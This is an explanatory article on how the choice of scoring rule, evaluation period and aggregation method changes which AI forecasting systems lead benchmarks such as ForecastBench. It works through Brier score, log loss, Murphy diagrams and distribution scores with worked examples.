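# How scoring windows and aggregation choices change which AI systems look best

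## Background: from single forecasts to a ranking

Researchers, companies and journalists compare AI systems by giving them the same tasks, scoring the results and listing the systems from best to worst. The order depends on the systems and on how they are scored, including which formula turns an answer into a number, which dates count and how the separate results are combined into one figure. People who make different but defensible scoring choices can end up with different winners, even if only the dates differ. For example, *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) ranked AI trading agents by their returns in two periods of 2025, and the model GPT-OSS-120B came last for January to April and first for May to August.

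Such comparisons usually rely on a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of how the field uses benchmarks, describes one as a dataset or set of datasets, together with a metric, that a research community has adopted as its shared way of comparing methods. In that description, the metric marks each output as a success or a failure and summarises those marks over the whole dataset. *DataPerf* (2022), a set of benchmarks for building better datasets, defines a leaderboard as a public summary of benchmark results. In practice, a leaderboard is usually a sorted table with one row and one headline number per system.

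### Forecasts and how questions resolve

Forecasting is good for studying the problem because a forecast stays on record and anyone can rescore it with another method. A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the chance of a stated event. The question needs a date and a description of the event clear enough that people can later agree on whether it happened.

ForecastBench (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes its questions from two kinds of source. Market questions come from sites where people bet on or forecast public events. Dataset questions combine a template with a published series of figures, for example whether the monthly number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain day. For each single dataset question, a system gives eight forecasts, for dates from seven days to ten years ahead.

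A question resolves when its outcome becomes known and someone records it. Forecasters then receive their scores, according to the forecasting site Metaculus. Waiting for the outcome ensures that no system can have seen the answer in its training data, but it can delay scoring for years. A ten-year question asked in 2026, for example, will not resolve until 2036.

Forecasting scores become informative only over many questions. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain isn't wrong just because the day stays dry, since three in ten such days should be dry.

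### Two formulas for one forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number. Most rankings of AI forecasters use one of two scoring rules. Here *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Log loss = −ln(*f*) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − *f*) if it did not

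Lower is better for both scores, and a perfect forecast gets 0. If a forecast gives an event a 70% chance and the event happens, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the log loss is −ln(0.7) = 0.357. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.7² = 0.49 and the log loss is −ln(0.3) = 1.204. A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693 either way.

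The usual summary of scores over several questions is their plain average. Suppose a system says 70% on ten questions and seven of the events happen, exactly the rate it forecast. Its average Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, and its average log loss is 0.611. A forecaster who judges the chances perfectly can therefore still score well above zero when those chances are not extreme. For this reason, comparing averages from two different sets of questions requires some correction.

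Both formulas are proper scoring rules, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Conventions differ between sources. An older Metaculus help page gives both formulas with the sign flipped, so that higher is better. Brier's original 1950 version adds the squared errors for "it happens" and "it does not happen", which doubles every score for a yes/no question, so the 0.09 above becomes 0.18. Brier scores from two sites can be compared directly only if both sites use the same convention.

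### From outputs to an order

Turning a set of forecasts into a ranking requires six decisions, and leaving a default in place counts as making one.

1. Score each forecast. Under a different scoring rule a confident miss may cost far more, so that a bold system drops below a cautious one.
2. Choose the moment that counts. Forecasters revise as news comes in, and a system that was right early can lose to one that was right on the last day if only the last forecast counts.
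3. Choose the evaluation period, the stretch of calendar time whose outcomes enter the ranking. Another stretch contains other events, and these may suit another system.
4. Adjust for unequal questions. A difficulty adjustment can lower a system that answered mostly easy questions, and how far it falls depends on the method.
5. Combine the tasks. An aggregation rule turns many results into one number or one order, and an average of the scores can favour a different system from a count of the tasks that each system won.
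6. Put the systems in order. Two systems a hair apart can take first and second place, or they can share a tier, a group that the data cannot tell apart.

ForecastBench, as Karger and colleagues describe it, uses the Brier score. All forecasts in a round are due on the same date, and teams that enter AI systems receive the questions only 24 hours beforehand. The scoring period has no fixed end, since the leaderboard changes nightly as questions resolve. Every system has to answer all 1,000 questions in a round, and the organisers replace missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast on market questions and with 50% on dataset questions. The leaderboard then ranks everyone by average score, though the organisers have since added a difficulty adjustment. Each of these choices is reasonable, but a competent person could have chosen differently.

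The steps also apply to systems that produce no probabilities. A trading agent, for example, outputs a list of trades, so the first decision is whether to score it by profit, by the size of its worst loss, or by some mixture. The other five decisions stay the same.

### Two yardsticks: superforecasters and market prices

Readers cannot tell from a ranking alone whether the top system is any good, so forecasting leaderboards include a reference line. Two kinds are common.

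The first is a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of geopolitical events, judged by Brier score. One group, the Good Judgment Project, won in all four years with forecasts from volunteers around the world (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in each tournament year. On ForecastBench the line marked "superforecasters" is the median forecast of a group of such people, which is harder to beat than a typical member's forecast because errors in opposite directions cancel.

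In 2024, the superforecasters were clearly ahead of every model on ForecastBench. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses statistical extrapolation to compare newer systems with them, and expects this method to become less reliable over time.

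How close AI systems appear to be to matching the superforecasters also depends on the scale used. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds replaced the leaderboard's average Brier score with an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. The superforecasters' 0.086 became 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 became 67.9%. The ranking stayed the same because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. But the date when a straight-line trend would have the best AI systems match the superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, only because a straight line on one scale is curved on the other. Both dates were still in the future when the institute published its July finding.

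The second yardstick is the price in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of $0.60 is commonly read as a 60% chance, because traders who think the event is likelier than the price implies will buy, those who think it less likely will sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, examined when this reading holds. If each trader's demand grows in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the traders' average belief. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average weighted by wealth.

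The economist Charles Manski had objected that there was little theory behind treating market prices as probabilities. In his model, traders stake everything whenever the price differs from their belief, so a price of $0.33 means only that a third of them put the chance above 33%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as an extreme case. They find that when traders are ordinarily cautious about risk and disagree moderately, the price is typically within a percentage point of their average belief, with the largest gaps near $0 and $1. No theory of trading can guarantee that the average belief is correct.

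In ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues also use the crowd forecast to score market questions that have not yet resolved. Each forecast's provisional score is its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast on the site the question came from. If a system said 70% and the crowd forecast is 60%, its score is 0.01. That score becomes 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A system's rank can therefore change overnight because the crowd forecast moved, even if no question resolved.

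The market price is hard to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions for a test, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying the market price supplied with each question, and none beat that price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecaster median came close to the price but did not clearly beat it, so a system that matches superforecasters has not necessarily beaten the market.

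### Three reasons why a ranking changes

When two rankings of the same systems disagree, the first thing to check is whether they answer different questions. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran AI agents for 50 days in live stock and prediction markets, and strong results in one market did not carry over to the other. The best agent for trading shares therefore need not be the best for event contracts. Such a difference between rankings is legitimate, and stating the task, dates and measure behind each ranking avoids confusion. If one agent really is better at trading shares, it should also tend to do better over the next 50 days, but a single 50-day run cannot establish that.

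Sometimes the order changes because the data are too noisy to settle it. Suppose every question in a tournament is a coin toss. One forecaster knows this, says 50% each time and scores 0.25 on every question. A rival says 60% each time and has a worse expected score of 0.26. But the rival finishes ahead if more than 55 of 100 events happen. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts the chance of such an upset at about 16% over 100 questions and about 2% over 400.

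Forecasters never know the true chances, so MacKay also derives a rule for comparing two forecasters directly. If their probabilities typically differ by *d*, the gap between their average Brier scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation of at most *d*/√*N*. For *d* = 0.1 and *N* = 100 that is 0.01, so a gap of less than about 0.02 could plausibly be luck. MacKay won a forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by 0.002 and concludes that the win was probably luck.

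The same difficulty affects the latest contests between human and AI forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 94% of the time. A rerun with new questions could easily reverse the order.

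The remaining reason is metric shopping, which means choosing the metric, the period or the aggregation after seeing which one favours a preferred system. Karger and colleagues point out that developers have a financial incentive to exaggerate their accuracy and to call their models state of the art. With two scoring rules, three possible moments and four possible periods, a developer can produce 24 rankings from one set of forecasts. These rankings will resemble one another, but two systems of nearly equal skill will often swap places between them, and the developer needs only one ranking that favours its system.

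Metric shopping therefore exploits noise, and it can look like a decision to ask a different question. A company that reports its agent's return from May to August may have cared about those months all along, or it may have tried January to April first and disliked the result. The published table would be the same either way. Readers can check that the company chose the dates before it saw the results only if it put its choice on record in advance.

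## Choosing a scoring rule for probabilities

Forecasting platforms use different scoring rules. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses a logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). The AI benchmarks Prophet Arena (*LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 2025) and ForecastBench both use the Brier score.

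The Brier score and log loss are two of infinitely many possible scoring rules. Both are proper, but some others are not, and those reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. Even two proper rules can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite orders.

### Which rules reward an honest report

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *f*. When lower scores are better, a scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected score than the honest one, *f* = *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected score.

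The Brier score is strictly proper. The event happens with probability *p*, which costs (1 − *f*)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − *p*, which costs *f*². Therefore:

Expected Brier score = *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term depends on the report, and it reaches its minimum of zero when *f* = *p*.

Log loss is strictly proper too:

Expected log loss = −*p* ln(*f*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

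The slope of this expression with respect to *f* is (*f* − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *f*)). It is negative when *f* is below *p* and positive when *f* is above *p*, so the expression is again lowest at *f* = *p*.

Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, looks like an equally sensible choice, but it fails:

Expected absolute error = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*f*

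If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and forecasts *f*, the expected absolute error is a straight line in *f*. The error is lowest at *f* = 1 if *p* is above one half, and at *f* = 0 if *p* is below one half. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, describes the same fault in the "naive linear score", which rewards the probability given to what happened. The best strategy under that score is to put nearly all the probability on the most likely outcome.

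Properness matters even when nobody is trying to game a leaderboard, because developers adjust a language model until its score improves. Under absolute error, they could improve the score of a well-calibrated system (one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time) by rounding every forecast to 0 or 1, which would destroy most of their information.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper. If an event has a 70% chance, then forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% all have the same expected accuracy, so a forecaster has no incentive either to report the true chance or to misreport it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. For systems that sort cases into two classes, accuracy was the most common metric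 at two of the three conferences, and few papers used the Brier score or log loss.

All of this assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. MacKay points out that a prize for first place alone gives forecasters slightly behind the leader a reason to exaggerate, even when the scoring rule is proper.

### Why proper rules disagree about imperfect forecasters

The expected Brier score above has two parts. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is unavoidable, since it remains even if the forecaster knows the true probability. The term (*f* − *p*)² is a penalty for being off. Every proper rule splits in this way, and Waghmare and Ziegel call the two parts entropy and divergence. For log loss they are:

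Unavoidable part = −*p* ln(*p*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Penalty = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

The unavoidable part is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so only the penalty affects the ranking. A forecaster who always knows the true probability has a penalty of zero and the best expected score under every proper rule. Real forecasters all make errors, and each rule measures those errors differently.

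Take ten events, of which nine happen. Forecaster X says 70% every time and forecaster Y says 99% every time.

X's Brier score = (9 × 0.09 + 0.49) / 10 = 0.130

Y's Brier score = (9 × 0.0001 + 0.9801) / 10 = 0.098

X's log loss = (9 × 0.357 + 1.204) / 10 = 0.441

Y's log loss = (9 × 0.010 + 4.605) / 10 = 0.470

Y wins on the Brier score and X wins on log loss. The next table splits each score, treating 90% as the true probability. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

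| | X says 70% | Y says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| of which unavoidable | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| of which penalty | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| Log loss | 0.441 | 0.470 |
| of which unavoidable | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| of which penalty | 0.116 | 0.144 |

X is 20 percentage points too low and Y is 9 points too high. The Brier penalty is the square of that error, so X's is about five times Y's. The log penalty depends on ratios. Y gave a 1% chance to something that happened 10% of the time, which is a tenth of the actual rate, while X gave it 30%, three times the actual rate.

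A longer tournament would not remove the disagreement between X and Y. If the events kept happening 90% of the time and neither forecaster changed, the two averages would stay the same. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the rule has to suit the use.

The direction of an error can matter as well as its size. Suppose the true probability is 90%, one forecaster says 85% and another says 95%. Their Brier penalties are equal at 0.0025, but the log penalty is 0.011 for the cautious forecaster and 0.021 for the bold one. Machete (2012) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that, in general, log loss favours the forecast nearer to 50% when two forecasts have equal errors on either side of the truth. The spherical rule, a third strictly proper formula, favours the bolder forecast. Its score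 for a forecast *f* is the probability given to the outcome divided by √(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²), and higher is better.

### What each rule assumes about decisions

The disagreement is easier to understand if the forecasts guide a decision. Suppose X and Y forecast whether each of ten machine parts is faulty, and nine are. A faulty part causes a $100 loss unless it is inspected. If an inspection costs $80, it is worth paying for when the chance of a fault is above 80%, so the decision threshold is 0.8.

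A manager who relies on X sees 70% and inspects nothing. Each of the nine faulty parts then costs $100 instead of the $80 for an inspection, so the avoidable cost is 9 × $20 = $180. A manager who relies on Y inspects all ten parts and wastes one inspection, for an avoidable cost of $80, so Y is the better choice. But if an inspection costs $95, the avoidable cost is 9 × $5 = $45 with X and $95 with Y, so X is better.

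More generally, let an unprevented loss cost 1 and prevention cost *t*, so that *t* is also the threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the two possible mistakes as an unnecessary review, which wastes *t*, and an unreviewed fault, which costs 1 − *t* more than necessary. X and Y lead to the same decisions at thresholds below 0.7 and from 0.99 upwards. In between, X's total avoidable cost over the ten parts is 9(1 − *t*) and Y's is *t*. These are equal at *t* = 0.9, so Y is better from 0.7 to 0.9 and X is better from 0.9 to 0.99.

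Proper scoring rules turn out to be nothing more than weighted sums of these avoidable costs over all thresholds. Any set of weights that are never negative gives a proper rule, and every proper rule for yes/no events, apart from some irregular cases, corresponds to a set of weights. Flores and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and credit Mark Schervish with recognising in 1989 that the sum runs over decisions with different costs. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, extended the result to other kinds of forecast. In symbols:

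Score = ∫ *w*(*t*) × (avoidable cost at threshold *t*) d*t*, for *t* from 0 to 1

The Brier score has the constant weight *w*(*t*) = 2, so all thresholds count equally. Log loss has *w*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is lowest at one half and rises without limit as *t* approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the average avoidable cost for X and Y in each part, and the weight that part receives.

| Threshold | X's average cost | Y's average cost | Brier weight | Log loss weight |
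|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 2 | 5.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 2 | 11.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 2 | 21.1 |
| 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 2 | 51.0 |

With equal weights, Y's advantage between 0.7 and 0.9 totals 0.040, while X's advantage between 0.9 and 0.99 totals only 0.008 because that range is shorter and its gaps are mostly smaller. With log loss weights, the totals are 0.116 for Y and 0.144 for X. These four totals are the penalties from the earlier table. A forecast error adds to the penalty only when the threshold lies between the forecast and the true probability, because otherwise the decision is the same.

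Log loss is much more sensitive than the Brier score to small errors near 0 and 1. Forecasting 52% for an event with a true probability of 50% adds 0.0008 to the expected log loss. Forecasting 4% for an event with a true probability of 2% adds 0.0063, about eight times as much. Both errors add 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

### Murphy diagrams and forecast dominance

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the avoidable cost directly. Their Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, shows average avoidable cost against the threshold, with one curve per forecaster. The area under each curve is half the forecaster's Brier score. The curves for X and Y coincide up to a threshold of 0.7, cross at 0.9 and meet again at 0.99.

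One forecaster dominates another, meaning it does at least as well under every proper rule, if and only if its curve is never above the other's. If the curves cross, each forecaster wins under some proper rule, so anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the results can choose the winner. Dominance is easy to check, because with real data you only need to compare the curves at, and just below, each probability that either forecaster stated.

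Ehm and colleagues found an example of dominance when they compared two sets of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters. One set came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economists' predictions, and the other from a statistical model that used only the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The economists had lower average costs at every threshold, although the difference was statistically clear only at low thresholds. They had up-to-date information about the current quarter that the model lacked. This fits a theoretical result the paper cites, that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed one dominates.

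Competing AI systems are seldom related in this way. Each probably has its own blind spots, and none uses its information perfectly, so there is no general reason to expect that their curves won't cross.

### How often the order changes in practice

The Brier score and log loss always rank forecasters the same way on a single yes/no question, because both improve whenever a forecaster gives more probability to what happened. They can disagree when scores are averaged over several questions, though not necessarily in most cases.

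When a question has three or more possible answers, log loss and the Brier score can rank two forecasters differently on that question alone. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana in a football match. One forecaster had given Brazil a 50% chance of winning, with 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss. Another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. Log loss favours the second forecaster, who gave the higher probability to a win. The Brier score favours the first, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the results that did not occur.

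Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, used a midterm exam at Stanford University to measure how much the choice of scoring rule changes rankings. Over five years, 1,030 students each answered 15 multiple-choice questions by assigning probabilities to the four possible answers. The exams were scored with the logarithmic rule, and Bickel rescored them with the quadratic rule (another form of the Brier score) and the spherical rule. For the whole exam, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.991 between the quadratic and logarithmic rules and at least as high for the other two pairs of rules.

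Even so, an individual's rank could change substantially. On one question, 10% of students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class under quadratic instead of logarithmic scoring. Bickel also re-examined a 1970 study by Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, who had concluded that different rules gave essentially the same rankings. In an experiment with 30 weather forecasters, the correlation between quadratic and logarithmic rankings was 0.876, but one participant would have ranked 11 places higher under quadratic scoring.

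Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, found far less agreement between the Brier score and log loss. They compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes/no questions on a website that asked the public about world events. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.15. The forecaster ranked third on the Brier score came last on log loss because of extreme forecasts that turned out wrong, and the forecaster ranked fourth moved up to first.

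The number of questions and the boldness of the forecasters probably explain much of the gap between the two studies' results. Over 21 questions, giving a 1% chance to a single event that then happens adds 4.6/21 = 0.22 to a forecaster's average log loss, and the best and worst of the ten forecasters were only 0.59 apart. The correlation of 0.15 is also a rough figure because it comes from ten people and 21 questions, and rankings are unlikely to disagree this much on a leaderboard with hundreds of questions.

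Merkle and Steyvers also tried rules that weight high and low thresholds differently. They used the beta family, in which the weight on threshold *t* is *t*^(α−1) × (1 − *t*)^(β−1). Setting α and β both to 1 gives equal weights, as in the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives log loss. High thresholds count for more when α is larger than β, and low thresholds when β is larger. With α = 9 and β = 3, the forecaster who ranked sixth on the Brier score came first.

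Such a rule can weaken the familiar conclusion that a crowd's average forecast beats the large majority of individuals. Merkle and Steyvers compared 624 people with the crowd average on the questions each person had answered. On the Brier score, the crowd average beat 519 of them (83%), and the share was similar for log loss. With α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which puts most of the weight on low thresholds, the crowd average beat only 333 (53%). It was good at predicting that things would stay as they were, but it often gave too low a probability to changes that did happen, which this rule penalises heavily. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend the rule for general use, partly because it gives almost the same score to any forecast between 70% and 100%.

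Ehm and colleagues drew Murphy diagrams for ten forecasters in an artificial dataset that Merkle and Steyvers had built to resemble their real one. One forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs, and five of the ten had the lowest cost outright at some threshold. So the claim that popular rules mostly agree is fair for symmetric rules applied to many forecasts, as at Stanford, but it doesn't extend to all proper rules. Even rules whose scores are highly correlated can rank different forecasters first when the top scores are close.

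### Training a language model on different rules

AI developers can also use a scoring rule to train a forecaster, so the choice of rule may affect more than the ranking. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote 8,041 yes/no questions about news events, held back 965 for testing and trained five copies of the model on the rest, each with a different strictly proper rule. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date. It produced eight answers to each training question, and the training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

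The rules were log loss, the Brier score, the spherical rule and two members of the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near one half. Everything else was the same. The table gives results on the held-out questions, with five answers per question. To compute the calibration error, Turtel and colleagues sorted forecasts into ten bands and averaged the gap between the mean forecast and the frequency of events in each band. Lower is better in every column.

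| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 |
| No forecasting training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 |

All five trained versions had better Brier scores than the original model. Ranking the six systems by log loss instead of the Brier score only swaps the top two. Each of those two came first on the rule it was trained on, which might suggest that developers should train on whatever rule a leaderboard uses.

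That conclusion would be premature, because the order reversed when Turtel and colleagues trained the log loss and Brier versions three more times each with different random starting conditions. The models trained on log loss now had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662 for those trained on the Brier score. The three models trained on the Brier score ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread about nine times the 0.0005 gap in the table. The ranking also depended on how the organisers collect answers, with Beta(2,8) first on both measures when they take one answer per question and the Brier version first when they take the median of five.

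The models differed more reliably in the kinds of error they made. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split forecasting error into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low on average), noise (variation unrelated to what happens) and a lack of information (too little variation that tracks what happens). Over the repeated runs, training on the Brier score produced forecasts with more information, while training on log loss produced less bias and less noise. The estimated probability of each difference was above 99.9%. Averaging many forecasts removes some of the noise, so a user who can do that might prefer the Brier version, while someone who acts on single forecasts might prefer the log loss version. An overall score does not show this difference. The experiment covers one base model and one set of questions, so other models may respond differently.

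Adding a reward for correct answers to a proper scoring rule can favor answers that are probably wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers models that choose an answer, state their confidence in it and are scored on both. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the log loss on the stated confidence is subtracted. The expected score of a model that honestly reports its confidence *p* is then *p* + *p* ln(*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). This is −0.19 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and −0.05 for one with a 1% chance, so the model does better by giving the answer that is almost certainly wrong and reporting 1% confidence. With the Brier score in place of log loss, the expected score is *p*², which always rises with the chance of being right.

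### Choosing between the Brier score, log loss and a weighted rule

The two common rules, the Brier score and log loss, differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1. Log loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has an infinite average log loss from then on.

MacKay defends this property, which some people consider a defect, by comparing forecasting to gambling. Gamblers who stake all their money on the wrong outcome have nothing left to bet. When gamblers bet the amounts that maximise long-run growth, the difference between their log score and the bookmaker's equals the logarithm of the factor by which their money has grown. Log loss therefore suits uses in which one overconfident forecast can do damage that many good ones can't repair.

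Organisers who use log loss usually need to cap forecasts. Turtel and colleagues moved any forecast below 0.1% or above 99.9% to that limit, which makes 6.9 the worst possible log loss. The choice of cap can change which system ranks first, so readers of a log loss leaderboard need to know it. Suppose 99 of 100 events happen, and one system forecasts 100% every time while another forecasts 95%. With a cap at 99.9%, the first system wins with a log loss of 0.070 against 0.081. With a cap at 99.99%, the first system's log loss rises to 0.092 and it loses.

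Log loss has another advantage when questions have more than two possible answers. It depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, so if Brazil wins, the forecaster who gave Brazil the highest probability gets the best score. Bickel argues that this makes log loss easier to defend in an exam, because under other rules a student could get fewer marks than a classmate who was less confident in the right answer. All the rules have this property for yes/no questions, so it is not a reason to prefer log loss there. Du recommends that evaluations always include log loss, whatever else they report.

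The Brier score is bounded and easy to explain, and a few extreme forecasts can't dominate the average. Its equal weighting of thresholds is harder to defend. A threshold of 90% counts as much as one of 5%, even for a user who needs only one of them (*One Curve, Different Weights*, 2026). Medical statisticians have raised the same objection. In a 2017 critique discussed by Flores and colleagues, Assel and others argued that the Brier score averages over thresholds that no doctor would consider, when a decision such as whether to take a biopsy might involve only risks between 5% and 20%.

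Flores and colleagues answer the critique with versions of the Brier score and log loss that count only a chosen range of thresholds. This matches the score to the decision and can change the ranking. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, X and Y from the earlier example are tied, since both forecasts lead to action every time. However, the restricted rule is no longer strictly proper. Forecasters have no reason to distinguish between 30% and 99% if that range isn't scored, and the results won't help a user whose threshold lies outside the chosen range.

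Less drastic rules give more weight to the important region without dropping the rest. For rare disasters such as earthquakes, MacKay describes a rule that gives a forecaster a score of 1 − *f* in every period and adds ln(*f*), which is negative, if an earthquake happens. Its weight at threshold *t* is 1/*t*, so a difference between two small probabilities counts more than an equal difference between two large ones. Raising a forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by almost 0.1 in every period, but reduces the loss if an earthquake happens from 13.8 to 2.3.

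To choose a rule from the beta family, Merkle and Steyvers suggest first deciding how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. The ratio α/(α + β) is the weight given to a false alarm as a share of the combined weight of a false alarm and a miss, so a value of 0.1 means that a miss is nine times as bad. The sum α + β reflects how certain the organisers are about that ratio. In their data, the sum made little difference to the ranking when the ratio was between 0.2 and 0.8, but it still mattered at more extreme ratios.

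Readers of a public leaderboard usually have many different thresholds, most of them unknown to its organisers. Ehm and colleagues say national weather centres are in the same position and recommend Murphy diagrams for such cases. If a leaderboard publishes every forecast with its outcome, and not just the averages, a reader who acts when the probability reaches 10% can find which system has the lowest loss at that threshold.

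## Choosing what kind of performance to score

The Brier score, log loss and their weighted variants all evaluate the probability a system gives to a yes/no event. Organisers can instead score a system's top-ranked answer, a forecast covering every value a quantity might take, or the money someone would make by acting on the forecast. Each kind of metric leaves something out, so a system can lead on one and trail on another with the same outputs.

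| Kind of metric | What it grades | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the top answer was right | How confident the system was |
| Probability score at one threshold | The chance given to one event, such as "more than 150 patients" | How far beyond the threshold the forecast or the outcome goes |
| Distribution score | The chances given to all possible values | Which values matter to the user |
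| Trading return | Profit from betting on the forecast at market prices | How wrong the forecast is, if it is on the right side of the price |

Accuracy is the crudest of these measures because it ignores how confident the system was. That does little harm when a task has a settled answer, such as a sum, and the user will act on the top answer anyway, but it matters much more when the system is predicting uncertain events.

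### Scoring a whole distribution

Many forecasts are of a quantity, such as the number of patients a hospital will admit next week. A forecaster can describe their uncertainty with quantiles. For example, they give the outcome a 90% chance of being at or below their 90th percentile, or p90.

Pinball loss is the score for one quantile. For a quantile at level *τ* (0.9 for p90), a forecast *v* and an outcome *y*:

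Pinball loss = *τ*(*y* − *v*) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − *τ*)(*v* − *y*) if it is below

At p90, the loss is 90 if the outcome is 100 above the forecast and 10 if it is 100 below. Because of this imbalance, forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the p90 they actually believe. Raising the forecast by one unit reduces the loss by 0.9 if the outcome lies above it and increases the loss by 0.1 if the outcome lies below. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 10% chance of lying above the forecast.

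The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the accuracy of the whole forecast distribution. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the outcome is *z* or less, and let *o*(*z*) be 1 if the outcome was *z* or less and 0 otherwise.

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*, over all values of *z*

The expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be *z* or less?", so CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. It also equals twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels. Lower scores are better, and they have the same unit as the quantity being forecast.

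Suppose two systems forecast a hospital's admissions. Both give a 50% chance to 100 patients, but the narrow forecast gives the other 50% to 200 patients and the wide forecast gives it to 600. Both give a 50% chance of more than 150 patients, so both get a Brier score of 0.25 on that question whatever happens. They differ only at thresholds between 200 and 600, where the narrow forecast gives no chance of exceeding the threshold and the wide one gives 50%.

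If 100 patients arrive:

Narrow CRPS = 100 × 0.25 + 400 × 0 = 25

Wide CRPS = 100 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.25 = 125

If 600 patients arrive:

Narrow CRPS = 100 × 0.25 + 400 × 1 = 425

Wide CRPS = 100 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.25 = 125

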